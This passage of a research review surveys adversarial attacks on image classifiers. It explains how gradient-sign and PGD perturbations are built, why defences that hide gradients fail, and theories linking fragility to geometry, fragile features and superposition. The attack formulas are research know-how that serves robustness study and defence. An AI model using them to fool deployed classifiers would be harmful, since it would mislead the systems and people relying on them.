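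Kashyap (2026), in *Feature-Spectral Fragility in Segmentation*, found a similar dependence on the data in networks that outline medical abnormalities. Kashyap filtered high frequencies out of the networks' internal activation maps rather than the input images, and measured how well the predicted outlines overlapped with the correct ones. A convolutional network's overlap score fell by 100% on images of bowel polyps but by only 9.4% on images of skin lesions. A transformer's score fell by 30.9% on the polyp images and 0.6% on the skin images. The study trained each network only once, and the two image collections differ in many respects, so it can't show why filtering lowered the scores more on polyps.

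Filtering an image and filtering activations are different tests. On the polyp images, removing high frequencies from the input reduced the convolutional network's performance by only 20%. In another type of network, training on images with altered frequencies reduced the performance drop from input filtering from 6.2% to 1.1%, but the drop from filtering activations stayed at 73.2%. The nonlinearities between layers create new frequencies, so a filter on the input can't remove every frequency that later layers use.

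### When the altered image is the problem

A network can fail on an altered image because it has lost a cue it needs or because the image looks unlike anything in its training data. Shuffling an image into a grid, for example, also creates straight lines where the pieces meet. Burgert and colleagues tested the effect of these lines by drawing them onto the unshuffled image. With an 8×8 grid, the lines alone cut the standard ResNet-50's relative accuracy to 54%, compared with 7% for the full shuffle. For ConvNeXt V2, the figures were 91% and 35%. So shuffling removes something these networks need, but for ResNet-50 a large part of the drop may come from the lines. The lines also interrupt some of the object's edges, so this control doesn't completely separate the two causes.

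The unfamiliarity of altered images also complicates comparisons between networks. The modern recipe for ResNet-50 includes training on images with erased rectangles or with patches pasted in from other photographs. The resulting network's higher score on shuffled images could mean that it relies less on local shape, or just that it was trained on images with sharp artificial boundaries.

Retraining on the altered images removes the unfamiliarity but produces a different network. The ImageNet classifier that scored over 50% on high frequencies alone shows that they contain useful information, but doesn't show that an ordinary classifier uses it. Şirin and colleagues' result is more informative about ordinary training because the retrained networks did better on images containing less information.

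A small drop in accuracy is easier to interpret than a large one, because a network that still does well on an altered image didn't need the missing cue for that image. The standard ResNet-50 could evidently do without about half of the high-frequency energy in most of the 16-category photographs. It might still use that detail on ordinary images and fall back on shape when the detail is missing. Burgert and colleagues tested for this by removing two cues at once from several collections of everyday photographs. Networks did best when only shape remained, worse when only texture remained, and very poorly when only colour remained.

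## Adversarial perturbations: how attacks work and the geometric explanations

An attack on a classifier resembles activation maximisation, except that the search starts from a correctly classified photograph instead of a blank image. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest perturbation $\delta$ that would produce a chosen wrong label $t$. They did this by minimising

$$c\,\|\delta\|_2^2 + L(x+\delta,\,t),$$

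where $L$ is the loss for label $t$ and all pixel values must stay in the valid range. A large $c$ favours a small perturbation and a small $c$ favours reaching the label, so they searched for the value of $c$ that gave the smallest successful perturbation.

This worked reliably, and on ImageNet people couldn't see the difference. Random noise did much less damage. Even noise that made handwritten digits hard to read left about half of them correctly classified. The perturbations also often fooled networks with other architectures, and networks trained on a different half of the data. Quirks memorised from particular training images can't easily explain the transfer between halves, because the two halves shared no images.

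Szegedy and colleagues also calculated upper limits on how much each layer can amplify a change in its input. Ten layers that can each double a change could together multiply it by 1,024. A small limit would rule out adversarial perturbations, but a large one doesn't prove that they exist, since a later layer may not respond to what an earlier layer amplified. They guessed that adversarial inputs lie in tiny pockets, too rare to turn up in a test set but so densely scattered that one lies near almost every image.

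### Following the gradient

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the slow search with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big).$$

The gradient shows how changing each pixel affects the loss for the true label $y$. The attack then moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss. If the loss were linear in the pixels, no other perturbation within the same L∞ limit would raise it more.

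A network that normally misclassified about 1% of handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of the perturbed images with $\varepsilon = 0.25$ and pixel values from 0 to 1. A change of 0.25 is visible, but the digits are nearly black and white, so people still read them easily.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{(s+1)} = \Pi\Big(x^{(s)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{(s)}, y)\big)\Big).$$

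The operation $\Pi$ moves any pixel value that has passed the limit back to the limit. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, with a limit of 8 and steps of 2, a pixel that starts at 100 can end anywhere from 92 to 108. If the gradient keeps the same sign, the pixel reaches 108 after four steps and stays there. If the sign changes, the pixel's value can reverse direction, which is impossible in a single step.

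PGD could still get stuck at a poor solution. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested this by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The searches ended at widely separated perturbations but reached similar losses. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, though restarts can't rule out a rare perturbation with a much higher loss.

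### Small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Take a linear score $w \cdot x$ with $n$ inputs and weights of equal size $m$. A perturbation that matches the sign of every weight changes the score by

$$w\cdot\delta = \varepsilon m n.$$

With random signs, most contributions cancel and the typical change is only $\varepsilon m\sqrt{n}$. For a colour image of 224×224 pixels, $n$ is 150,528 and $\sqrt{n}$ is about 388, so the aligned perturbation changes the score about 388 times as much as a typical random one. If every value changes by 1/255, the aligned perturbation changes the score by about $590m$ and the random one by about $1.5m$.

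This explains why random noise is much less harmful, and it correctly predicts that simple models are vulnerable. A linear classifier that told 3s from 7s had a 1.6% error rate, which rose to 99% under a gradient-sign attack with $\varepsilon = 0.25$. On this account, attacks transfer because a perturbation only needs to point roughly along the gradient, and networks trained on the same task may have similar gradients. When a shallow linear classifier and a deeper network both misclassified an image perturbed to fool the deeper one, they gave the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. For a classifier built from units that respond only near particular points, the figure was 54.3%.

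*Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) infers from the linear account that all linear classifiers are vulnerable and that the problem gets worse with more inputs. Neither has to be true, because the argument leaves out how far apart the classes are. Suppose every pixel is 0.6 in one class and 0.4 in the other. A linear classifier with equal weights and a threshold halfway between the classes fails only if every pixel moves by 0.1, or about 25 steps of 1/255. Quadrupling the number of pixels quadruples both the effect of the perturbation and the difference between the classes. Szegedy and colleagues had already found that linear classifiers trained with heavy weight decay needed larger perturbations.

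Deep networks are also only partly linear. A ReLU network is exactly linear within small regions of the input space, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) counted how many of these regions an attack crosses. An image and its perturbed version were in different regions, and the gradient-sign direction crossed more boundaries between regions than a random direction. These results show that the linear argument is an approximation even for small perturbations. The paper goes further and concludes that they falsify the assumption behind the linear account, which seems too strong because the slope may change only slightly at each crossing.

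### Errors near every point on a sphere

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Spheres*, asked whether high-dimensional geometry makes any slightly imperfect classifier vulnerable to small perturbations. Their data were points on two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the task was to tell which sphere a point came from.

A ReLU network trained on 50 million points in 500 dimensions made no errors on 20 million new ones. An attack that moved points only along their own sphere still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart.

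On a sphere in $n$ dimensions, any single coordinate is typically only about $1/\sqrt{n}$ from zero, so almost all points lie near the equator, whichever direction one calls north. Suppose a classifier gets 1% of the inner sphere wrong. The arrangement that keeps errors as far as possible from the average point is a single cap around one pole. But in 500 dimensions, a cap that contains 1% of the points extends to a height of only 0.10, because there is so little of the sphere above that. The average point is therefore only about 0.10 from an error. In general, for an error rate $\mu$, the greatest possible average distance is roughly

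$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)$ is the number of standard deviations above the mean that a bell-curve variable exceeds with probability $\mu$. Doubling the distance from 0.10 to 0.21 would require reducing the error rate from 1% to less than two in a million. Trained networks of three different designs came close to this limit.

The theorem applies only to classifiers that make errors, so it doesn't show that vulnerability is inevitable. A classifier that measures a point's distance from the centre makes no errors. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that produces a nearly perfect classifier for this data, even under attack.

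Gilmer and colleagues also found that the result doesn't carry over directly to images. For handwritten digits, they constructed a hypothetical set of errors that contained 1% of the digits at an average distance of 6.59. A real convolutional network with 0.7% errors had an average distance of only 1.3, so something other than its error rate must have brought its errors closer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also says that concentration in high dimensions probably doesn't explain practical attacks by itself, since photographs aren't spread evenly over a sphere.

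### Boundaries that lie close to the data

The set with an average distance of 6.59 had a flat boundary, perpendicular to a direction in which digits vary a lot. Gilmer and colleagues drew another flat boundary perpendicular to a direction in which digits hardly vary. Only 0.01% of digits fell on the wrong side, so this boundary would cause fewer errors than the first. But its average distance from the data was 0.084, about 1/78 of the first boundary's.

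A two-dimensional example shows how training could leave a boundary in such a position. Let one class be at $u = 1$ and the other at $u = -1$, with $v = 0$ for every training point, and let the classifier use the sign of

$$u + Kv.$$

The value of $K$ doesn't affect the classifier's output on training points, but it sets their distance from the boundary, $1/\sqrt{1+K^2}$, which is 1 when $K$ is 0 and about 0.01 when $K$ is 100. Since $v$ is zero at every training point, gradient descent never changes $K$ from its initial value. Weight decay would shrink $K$, which may help explain why weight decay made Szegedy and colleagues' linear classifiers harder to fool. Tanay and Griffin called this arrangement boundary tilting.

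Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, extend the idea to deep networks and curved data. They assume that natural images lie on or near a surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the input space. In their account, training first pulls the decision boundary close to this surface, then pushes shallow dimples into it so that the boundary passes just below the images of one class and just above those of the other. The network's score changes steeply away from the surface, so shallow dimples are enough to make confident predictions. An attack can then cross the boundary by moving a short distance off the surface, in a direction largely unrelated to the other class's appearance. This would explain why perturbations usually look like noise.

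Shamir and colleagues observed both phases in networks with two or three inputs. For a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell during the first few passes through the data and then fluctuated. But the distance was already small before training, as one would also expect from concentration in high dimensions.

For real images, they approximated the surface with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it. In their examples, the part of a perturbation along this surface barely affected the network's scores, while the part perpendicular to it nearly changed the label. Attacks restricted to the surface needed much larger perturbations, and on small images they made meaningful changes, such as shortening a plane's wings to make it look like a bird.

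These results fit the model, but the difference in perturbation size could have other explanations. If the surface has 1% as many dimensions as the input space, a random direction has only about a tenth of its length along the surface. An attack confined to the surface would then typically need a perturbation about ten times larger, even against a network with no dimples. Gilmer and colleagues' attack never left the data surface, so not every adversarial perturbation has to leave it. Shamir and colleagues leave attack transfer as an open problem.

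Geometric explanations describe where the decision boundary is, but not whether the perturbation uses patterns that help predict the label or exploits interference between overlapping features. Experiments that change the training data or the representation address those questions more directly.

### Which frequencies perturbations use

Adversarial perturbations often look like fine noise, so researchers suspected that they consist mainly of high frequencies. Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) found in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* that this depends on the dataset. They ran PGD but kept only selected frequencies of the gradient at each step, then measured the network's accuracy under each restricted attack.

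On CIFAR-10, high-frequency attacks did the most damage to ordinarily trained networks, while low-frequency attacks worked better on adversarially trained ones. On ImageNet and a smaller version of it, low to middle frequencies were the most influential even before adversarial training. Adversarial training improved robustness across the spectrum but did not reverse this pattern. Maiya and colleagues report that results depended on the dataset in a similar way with other architectures, image sizes and L2 attacks.

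They also trained networks on images after randomly removing 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies, then tested the networks on ordinary images. Accuracy fell by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on the smaller ImageNet and 35% on ImageNet itself. Low frequencies therefore seem to matter more for ImageNet, which is consistent with low-frequency attacks having a greater effect there.

*A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) adds that the frequencies in a perturbation depend on which frequencies the network relies on, as well as on the dataset. For example, a linear model's strongest L2 perturbation is a scaled copy of its weights, so it has exactly the frequencies that the model uses. Blurring images before classification is therefore unlikely to be a general defence, because it would leave low-frequency perturbations mostly intact.

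Maiya and colleagues found that training on low-frequency perturbations made networks robust to attacks at the same frequencies, whereas Yin and colleagues had found that training on random fog-like noise reduced accuracy in fog.

### Sound and text

The linear argument also applies to recurrent networks, with time steps in place of pixels. If a unit keeps a running total, $h_t = h_{t-1} + x_t$, a change of 0.01 in the same direction at each of 100 steps moves the total by 1, while changes of the same size in random directions typically move it by about 0.1. If the unit instead keeps only 90% of its value at each step, the aligned changes add up to less than 0.1, because the earlier ones fade. So the near-perfect memory that helps a recurrent network hold information also lets small perturbations accumulate. Goodfellow and colleagues include LSTMs among the designs made deliberately close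 to linear so that they are easier to train.

An attacker can change a speech recording much as they would an image. A second of sound sampled 16,000 times is a list of 16,000 numbers, and the gradient gives the effect of changing each one. But a change with a small norm may still be audible, since people hear some frequencies better than others and a loud sound can mask a quieter one.

Text is different because there is nothing between one word and the next. Networks represent each word by a vector, and an attacker could move that vector slightly, but the result would usually not correspond to any word. The attacker has to replace the word instead. If words $a$ and $b$ have vectors $e_a$ and $e_b$, replacing $a$ with $b$ changes the loss by approximately

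$$(e_b - e_a)\cdot\nabla_{e_a} L.$$

This estimate ranks possible replacements, but the attacker still has to run the network on the best ones, because the vectors may be far apart and the loss may not be linear between them. The attacker can't test every combination, because a 20-word sentence with ten alternatives for each word has about $7\times10^{20}$ versions.

Keeping the true label the same is also harder in text. Changing "good" to "bad" in a film review alters one word but reverses the meaning, so the network should change its answer. Attacks on text therefore need a rule about meaning as well as a limit on the number of changes. The experiments on spheres and image surfaces don't settle whether their explanations hold under such rules.

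### Training against attacks

Mądry and colleagues write the goal of adversarial training as

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

The inner maximization is the attack, and the outer minimization is ordinary training on the perturbed inputs it produces. The attack has to be rerun throughout training because the perturbations that most increase the loss change as the weights change.

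Goodfellow and colleagues had trained networks on examples from the gradient-sign attack. On handwritten digits, this reduced the error rate under the same attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random changes of the same size left it at 86.2%, as expected if random changes mostly cancel. But Mądry and colleagues found that when the allowed perturbations were large, networks trained on single-step attacks were not robust to PGD, because they had learned to handle only the narrow set of perturbations that one step produces.

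Training with PGD worked better, provided the network was large enough. Very small networks trained this way assigned every image to the same class. The table shows the results for a wide ResNet trained with PGD on CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to 8/255.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| Single gradient-sign step | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |
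| PGD, 7 steps, made against another adversarially trained copy | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps, made against an ordinarily trained copy | 86.0% |

Perturbations made against the ordinary copy hardly affected the robust network. Whether an attack transfers therefore depends on how the networks were trained, as well as on their task and architecture.

Researchers now usually compare defences on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks. *Initial Query* reproduces the leaderboard's CIFAR-10 table with models up to 2024. At a perturbation limit of 8/255, the top entry is a network from 2023 with 71.07% robust accuracy and 93.27% accuracy on unperturbed images. The attacks still cause it to misclassify about a quarter of the images it otherwise classifies correctly, even though it was trained on an additional 50 million synthetic images. Newer networks may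 have passed it. *VanillaBench* (2026) reports that the leaderboard's limit for ImageNet is 4/255, so robust accuracies on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 aren't directly comparable.

### Defences that only stopped the attack

Many defences seemed to work until someone tried a stronger attack. One was defensive distillation, which trains a second network to reproduce the output probabilities of the first. Existing attacks failed to find adversarial perturbations for networks trained this way, but *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), by Carlini and Wagner, introduced stronger attacks and showed that the defence had only limited value.

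A two-class network with score $s$ shows how a defence can block an attack without improving robustness. If the network assigns the correct class probability $1/(1+e^{-s})$, the gradient of its loss is

$$\nabla_x L = -\frac{1}{1+e^{s}}\,\nabla_x s.$$

At $s = 5$, the fraction is about 0.007, which is small but usable. Multiplying the score by 20 everywhere doesn't change any prediction or any image's distance to the boundary. But it shrinks the fraction to about $4\times10^{-44}$, which a computer working at ordinary precision may round to zero. A gradient attack then has no direction to follow and fails. An attacker who uses the gradient of $s$ instead would succeed as easily as before.

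A failed attack is therefore weak evidence of robustness unless there is reason to think it would have found any perturbation that existed. Robust accuracy measured this way is only an upper limit on the true value. In Mądry and colleagues' table, the estimate for the same network was ten points lower under the strongest direct attack than under the weakest. A proof that no perturbation within the limit causes an error would establish robustness, but finding the nearest error exactly is generally computationally intractable.

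Mądry and colleagues point out that Shaham and colleagues reported 70% accuracy when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.7, on a scale from 0 to 1. But a change of up to 0.5 per pixel is enough to turn any image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier could have been that robust. The attack used in the test must have missed perturbations that would have fooled the classifier.

Comparing attacks can reveal the same problem. An attack with access to the network's gradients should do at least as well as one without it, so if it does worse, the gradients are probably misleading. *Auto-ART* (2026) compares the two kinds of attack to screen networks before full testing. Passing such checks rules out some known ways for an attack to fail, but a defence may still block the standard attacks in a way the checks don't cover. Proper testing of a new defence therefore also requires attacks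 designed specifically against it.

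## Changing the training data or the internal representation to find the cause of fragility

Geometry can show that a decision boundary lies close to the data, but not which of several possible causes put it there. In the boundary-tilting example, the classifier uses the sign of $u + Kv$. If $v$ is zero in every real image, the size of $K$ is an accident of training. If $v$ varies faintly with the class, training favors a large $K$ because $v$ helps predict the label. In both cases, the boundary can be equally close to the data, and an attack will mostly change $v$.

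One way to tell the cases apart is to train a second network on the attacked images, labelled with the attack's target class, and then test it on ordinary images. The second network will learn that $v$ predicts the label. This helps it classify ordinary images if $v$ varies with their class, but not if $v$ is zero in them.

### Training on wrong labels

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, ran this experiment on CIFAR-10:

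1. They trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on the original images.
2. They picked a target class for each training image, either at random or by always taking the next class in the list, so that the target for every cat was "deer".
3. They ran 100 steps of PGD to push the network's answer towards the target, with an L2 limit of 0.5. Spread evenly over the image, that is a change of about 2/255 in each value.
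4. They replaced each image's label with its target and trained a new network on these images alone.
5. They tested the new network on unaltered test images with the correct labels.

Almost every label in the new training set looks wrong to a person, but networks trained on it still learned to classify ordinary images. The same happened when Ilyas and colleagues repeated the experiment on nine broad groups of ImageNet classes.

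| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Nine ImageNet groups |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, next class as target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The next-class version is the more demanding test because its training set labels every image that looks like a cat as "deer". A network that learned only the visible content would therefore misclassify nearly every test image, so the 43.7% accuracy must come from the perturbations.

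Ilyas and colleagues explain this with two definitions. For labels $y = \pm 1$ and a property $f$ that averages zero over the data, the property is useful if the first of these conditions holds and robustly useful if the second does too:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big] > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[\min_{\delta}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\big] > 0.$$

A fragile pattern predicts the label but no longer does so after a small adversarial change to the image. Ilyas and colleagues infer that image collections contain many such patterns, and that networks are vulnerable because they use them. Training for accuracy alone does not favor a cat's ears over an invisible pattern that predicts "cat" equally well.

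For example, suppose each input consists of two numbers: a broad value that averages $y$ with a standard deviation of 1, and a faint value that averages $0.1y$ with a standard deviation of 0.05. Because the faint value is more reliable, the most accurate classifier weights it 40 times as heavily as the broad one. This classifier is right 98.7% of the time, compared with 84% for the broad value alone. Shifting the faint value by 0.2 against the true class cuts its accuracy to 9%. If the shifted examples are then relabeled with the opposite class, the best classifier for them uses the broad value backwards and the faint value correctly, and it is right 91% of the time on unaltered examples. Ignoring the faint value would protect against most of the attack but lower ordinary accuracy by almost 15 percentage points.

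The perturbations might also have added a little visible content from the target class. With random targets this could help, because the rest of the visible content is unrelated to the label. Ilyas and colleagues report that Goh measured this leakage and found it could account for a small amount of accuracy. They also made perturbations against an adversarially trained network, which should depend much less on fragile patterns. New networks trained on those images scored 25.2% with random targets and 5.8% with next-class targets, compared with 10% for guessing. Visible content can therefore leak when an attack relies on changing it, but leakage doesn't explain why training with next-class targets succeeded.

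Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the fragile patterns. For each training image, they took another photograph at random and adjusted its pixels until the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network responded to it as it did to the training image. They then trained a new network on the adjusted images in the ordinary way. It classified 85.4% of clean test images correctly, and 48.2% under an L2 attack of size 0.25. A network trained in the ordinary way on the original images classified 4.5% correctly under the same attack. When they used an ordinary network to adjust the images instead, accuracy under the attack was 0.8%. Changing only the data can therefore make a network more robust, although adversarial training reached 82.5%.

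### Perturbations that teach nothing, and patterns that few methods learn

Some perturbations don't use fragile patterns, so these patterns can't be the only cause of vulnerability. Ilyas and colleagues describe work from 2019 in which Nakkiran built perturbations that don't transfer to other networks, and new networks could not learn to classify images from them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such perturbations adversarial bugs, meaning blind spots of one particular set of weights. But Nakkiran had to design the attack to avoid transfer, so ordinary attacks may still rely mostly on fragile patterns.

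Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, object that a pattern should count as useful only if it helps under several kinds of training. They built image sets that contained mainly robust or mainly fragile patterns by matching a network's last hidden layer. Besides ordinary supervised training, they tried three methods that don't use labels. Contrastive learning gives altered copies of an image similar representations, masked-image modelling fills in hidden patches, and diffusion training removes added noise. They then trained a linear classifier on each representation. The table gives each method's accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, as a share of its accuracy with natural images.

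| Training method | Robust patterns | Fragile patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 88.0% | 64.5% |
| Diffusion | 86.1% | 14.1% |
| Contrastive | 77.5% | 7.4% |

On CIFAR-10 the gap was smaller, with contrastive learning reaching 43.3% from fragile patterns and 79.1% from robust ones.

Li and colleagues conclude that fragile patterns are shortcuts tied to one kind of training. This is compatible with the claim that these patterns predict labels, and the supervised result supports that claim. A pattern that barely changes the pixels contributes little to filling in a patch or removing noise, so training on those tasks does little to make a network represent it. Li and colleagues did not use the relabelled perturbations, so their results are not direct evidence about the 63.3%.

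Their results weaken the claim about robust data more. Networks trained on the supposedly robust images by methods other than supervised learning were hardly robust. The supervised network also had limited robustness under AutoAttack with an L∞ limit, whereas Ilyas and colleagues had used L2 attacks. Changing the data therefore gave narrower protection than it first appeared to.

### How overlapping features help an attack

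Another possible cause is the network's internal representation. When features are in superposition, an attacker can change one feature's readout by changing others, and Elhage and colleagues suggested that this might explain adversarial perturbations.

The five-feature pentagon can serve as a small classifier. Each class has one input, and the true class is the one with the largest input. The network computes $h = Wx$ in the plane and gives class $i$ the score $w_i \cdot h$. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, prove that, for a given L2 norm, the best perturbation for raising class 2 relative to class 1 satisfies

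$$\delta \;\propto\; W^\top (w_2 - w_1) = (-0.69,\; 0.69,\; 1.12,\; 0,\; -1.12).$$

The two largest changes are to inputs 3 and 5, which are irrelevant to whether input 1 or input 2 is larger.

Suppose the inputs are (1, 0.6, 0.2, 0, 0.2). Class 1 is correct and scores 1.09, while class 2 scores 0.81. A perturbation of norm 0.2 changes the inputs to about (0.93, 0.67, 0.32, 0, 0.08). Input 1 is still clearly the largest, but class 2 now scores 0.99 and class 1 scores 0.90. A perturbation of the same norm applied only to inputs 1 and 2 would have had about half the effect, and class 1 would still have scored higher.

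With five dimensions and five directions at right angles, the scores would equal the inputs. Class 2 could then get the highest score only if it had the largest input, which would make it the true class.

Stevinson and colleagues trained networks on tasks of this kind, with 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 30 in 10 and 90 in 30. PGD's perturbations had average cosine similarities of 0.97, 0.96 and 0.92 with the predicted ones, compared with about zero for random directions. This match confirms that the formula describes what PGD does, but it is weak evidence that overlap causes the fragility, because the formula gives the best direction whether or not the class directions overlap.

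Their experiments on removing the overlap are more convincing. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned directions at right angles to each other, and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded at any size tested. In another experiment, they forced one class direction to stay at right angles to all the others. Attacks between the other classes then had no effect on that class's inputs.

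Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, used the original toy task, in which a network reconstructs its inputs. They trained 30 networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions, using data of varying sparsity. Sparser data led to more superposition, and vulnerability rose with it. For attacks designed to corrupt one chosen feature, the correlation between superposition and vulnerability was about 0.99.

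The intervention changed sparsity, though, so it changed the data along with the representation. Gorton and Lewis argue that sparser inputs should by themselves make attacks harder, because fewer ReLUs are active. They also held sparsity fixed and trained the networks adversarially, which lowered superposition. In the pair of networks they compared in detail, average interference was about twice as high in the ordinarily trained network as in the adversarially trained one.

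Vulnerability depends on how features are arranged as well as on the amount of superposition. It dipped when the networks' features formed opposite pairs, even though superposition was increasing. A likely reason is that a feature in such a pair overlaps with only one other, and the overlap is negative, so ReLU can remove it.

### Why some attacks transfer

Ilyas and colleagues attribute the transfer of attacks between networks to their training data. Networks trained on similar images learn similar fragile patterns, so a perturbation that changes those patterns affects all the networks. To test this, they trained five architectures on the next-class images made with the ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's perturbations most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from these images. Five architectures are a small sample, and they differ in many ways, but the results could have contradicted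 the explanation. Li and colleagues found that attacks transferred poorly between networks trained by different methods, as one would expect if those networks rely on different patterns.

Superposition offers a geometric explanation. Suppose a second network arranges the same five features around the pentagon in the order 1, 3, 5, 2, 4. The perturbation above still lowers input 1 and raises input 2, which favours class 2. But its changes to inputs 3 and 5 now favour class 1, and the two effects cancel exactly, so the gap between the two class scores doesn't change.

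The attack transfers perfectly if the second network's arrangement is only a rotation of the first, because rotating every direction leaves all the products $w_i \cdot w_j$ unchanged. So the rotations that Guth and colleagues found between separately trained networks would not prevent the attack from transferring.

Stevinson and colleagues tested this with seven classes in two dimensions, varying which inputs tended to be active together. When the inputs were independent, networks with different random starts arranged the classes differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. Correlating the inputs in pairs raised transfer to 33%. When each class tended to be active with its neighbours in a fixed circular order, the networks learned nearly identical arrangements and 98% of attacks transferred.

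In this experiment, correlations in the data determine the geometry, and the geometry determines transfer. This fits the explanation from shared patterns, which also traces transfer to what the networks' training data have in common. However, there are few ways to arrange seven classes in two dimensions, so transfer rates may be quite different in larger networks.

### From toy networks to image classifiers

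Testing the idea in a real classifier is harder because nobody can read its superposition directly from the weights, so Gorton and Lewis used the reconstruction error of a sparse autoencoder as a proxy. They compared ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet to resist attacks of different strengths. With the same number of active directions, autoencoders reconstructed the more robust networks' activations more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as less superposition.

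They say they have no other hypothesis for the lower error, but a plausible one is that adversarial training removes some of the information in a layer, leaving simpler activations. An autoencoder could reconstruct those more accurately even if the remaining directions overlapped as much as before.

The paper calls its network ResNet-18 but gives the widths of its four stages as 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048, which are those of the larger ResNet-50. ResNet-18's last stage has only 512 channels. The comparison between levels of robustness could hold for either network, but it is unclear which one the paper measured.

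Gorton and Lewis also found that PGD raised the average number of active autoencoder directions in the last stage from 126 to 351. A single gradient-sign step hardly changed that number. Interference could explain the rise, though other unusual inputs might also activate more directions.

Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer before the final classifier of a vision transformer, an image network built from the same kind of layers as a language model. If the class directions overlap, an attack that makes the network mistake a truck for a car should also change the scores for horse and ship, in proportion to how closely each class's direction aligns with the difference between the car and truck directions. The researchers compared these predicted changes with the actual ones, leaving out the two classes involved in the attack.

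| Dimensions per class | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 correlation | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| CIFAR-100 correlation | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.34 |

Part of this agreement follows from the design, because the network computes every class score from the same few activations. An attack that moves those activations towards "car" must also change the other scores. With only two dimensions for CIFAR-10's ten classes, the activations have few other directions to move in. The correlation is good evidence about how side effects spread, but weaker evidence that overlap made the attack possible.

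In the last column, with ten dimensions for ten classes, attacks still succeeded even though the predicted pattern had almost disappeared. So overlap between class directions is enough to make the toy networks vulnerable, but it doesn't seem to be necessary in real ones. Overlap in earlier layers might still contribute.

Even without a narrow layer, stronger weight decay reduced the representation's effective number of dimensions from 29 to 6, and the CIFAR-10 correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Stevinson and colleagues suggest that ordinary regularisation may create vulnerability. But these measurements concern the form of successful attacks, not how often attacks succeed, and Szegedy and colleagues had found that weight decay made linear classifiers harder to fool.

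### When robust networks use more features

If superposition causes vulnerability, adversarial training should reduce it. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tested this prediction on several architectures. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each layer, calculated the share $p_i$ of the total activation that each direction accounts for, and defined the number of effective features as

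$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big).$$

Four directions with equal shares give $F = 4$. If one direction has 97% and the other three have 1% each, $F$ is about 1.2. Dividing $F$ by the number of units gives their measure of superposition.

Adversarial training raised the number of effective features to as much as twice its original value on tasks with two classes, but lowered it by up to 60% on tasks with ten. Single-layer networks with 8 hidden units lost features, while those with 512 gained them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the number of effective features fell by up to half in early layers and rose up to fourfold in deep layers. The gain in the deep layers disappeared when the network was a quarter as wide. Bereska and colleagues conclude that networks become robust by adding features when they have spare capacity and by dropping features when they are short of it.

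This contradicts the prediction that robustness always comes with fewer features per unit. It is weaker evidence against interference as a cause, because $F$ measures how evenly activity is spread over the directions, not how much the directions overlap. A layer of 512 channels could go from 50 features to 200 and still have room for all of them at right angles. Bereska and colleagues recommend using the counts only for comparisons, since the absolute numbers depend on the autoencoder, and they don't claim to have established causation.

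Bereska and colleagues' results also conflict less with Gorton and Lewis's than they seem to. By Bereska and colleagues' account, adversarial training should be more likely to remove features on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, because distinguishing 1,000 classes is much harder than distinguishing ten. But the two studies used different measures, and neither applied its measure to the other's networks.

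### Which explanations conflict

The linear argument and the superposition argument describe the same fact at two levels. The vector $W^\top(w_2 - w_1)$ is the gradient of the difference between two class scores, and a gradient attack follows it whether or not anyone interprets the representation. The linear argument, from Goodfellow and colleagues, explains why many small changes along a gradient add up, while superposition explains why the gradient includes inputs unrelated to the two classes.

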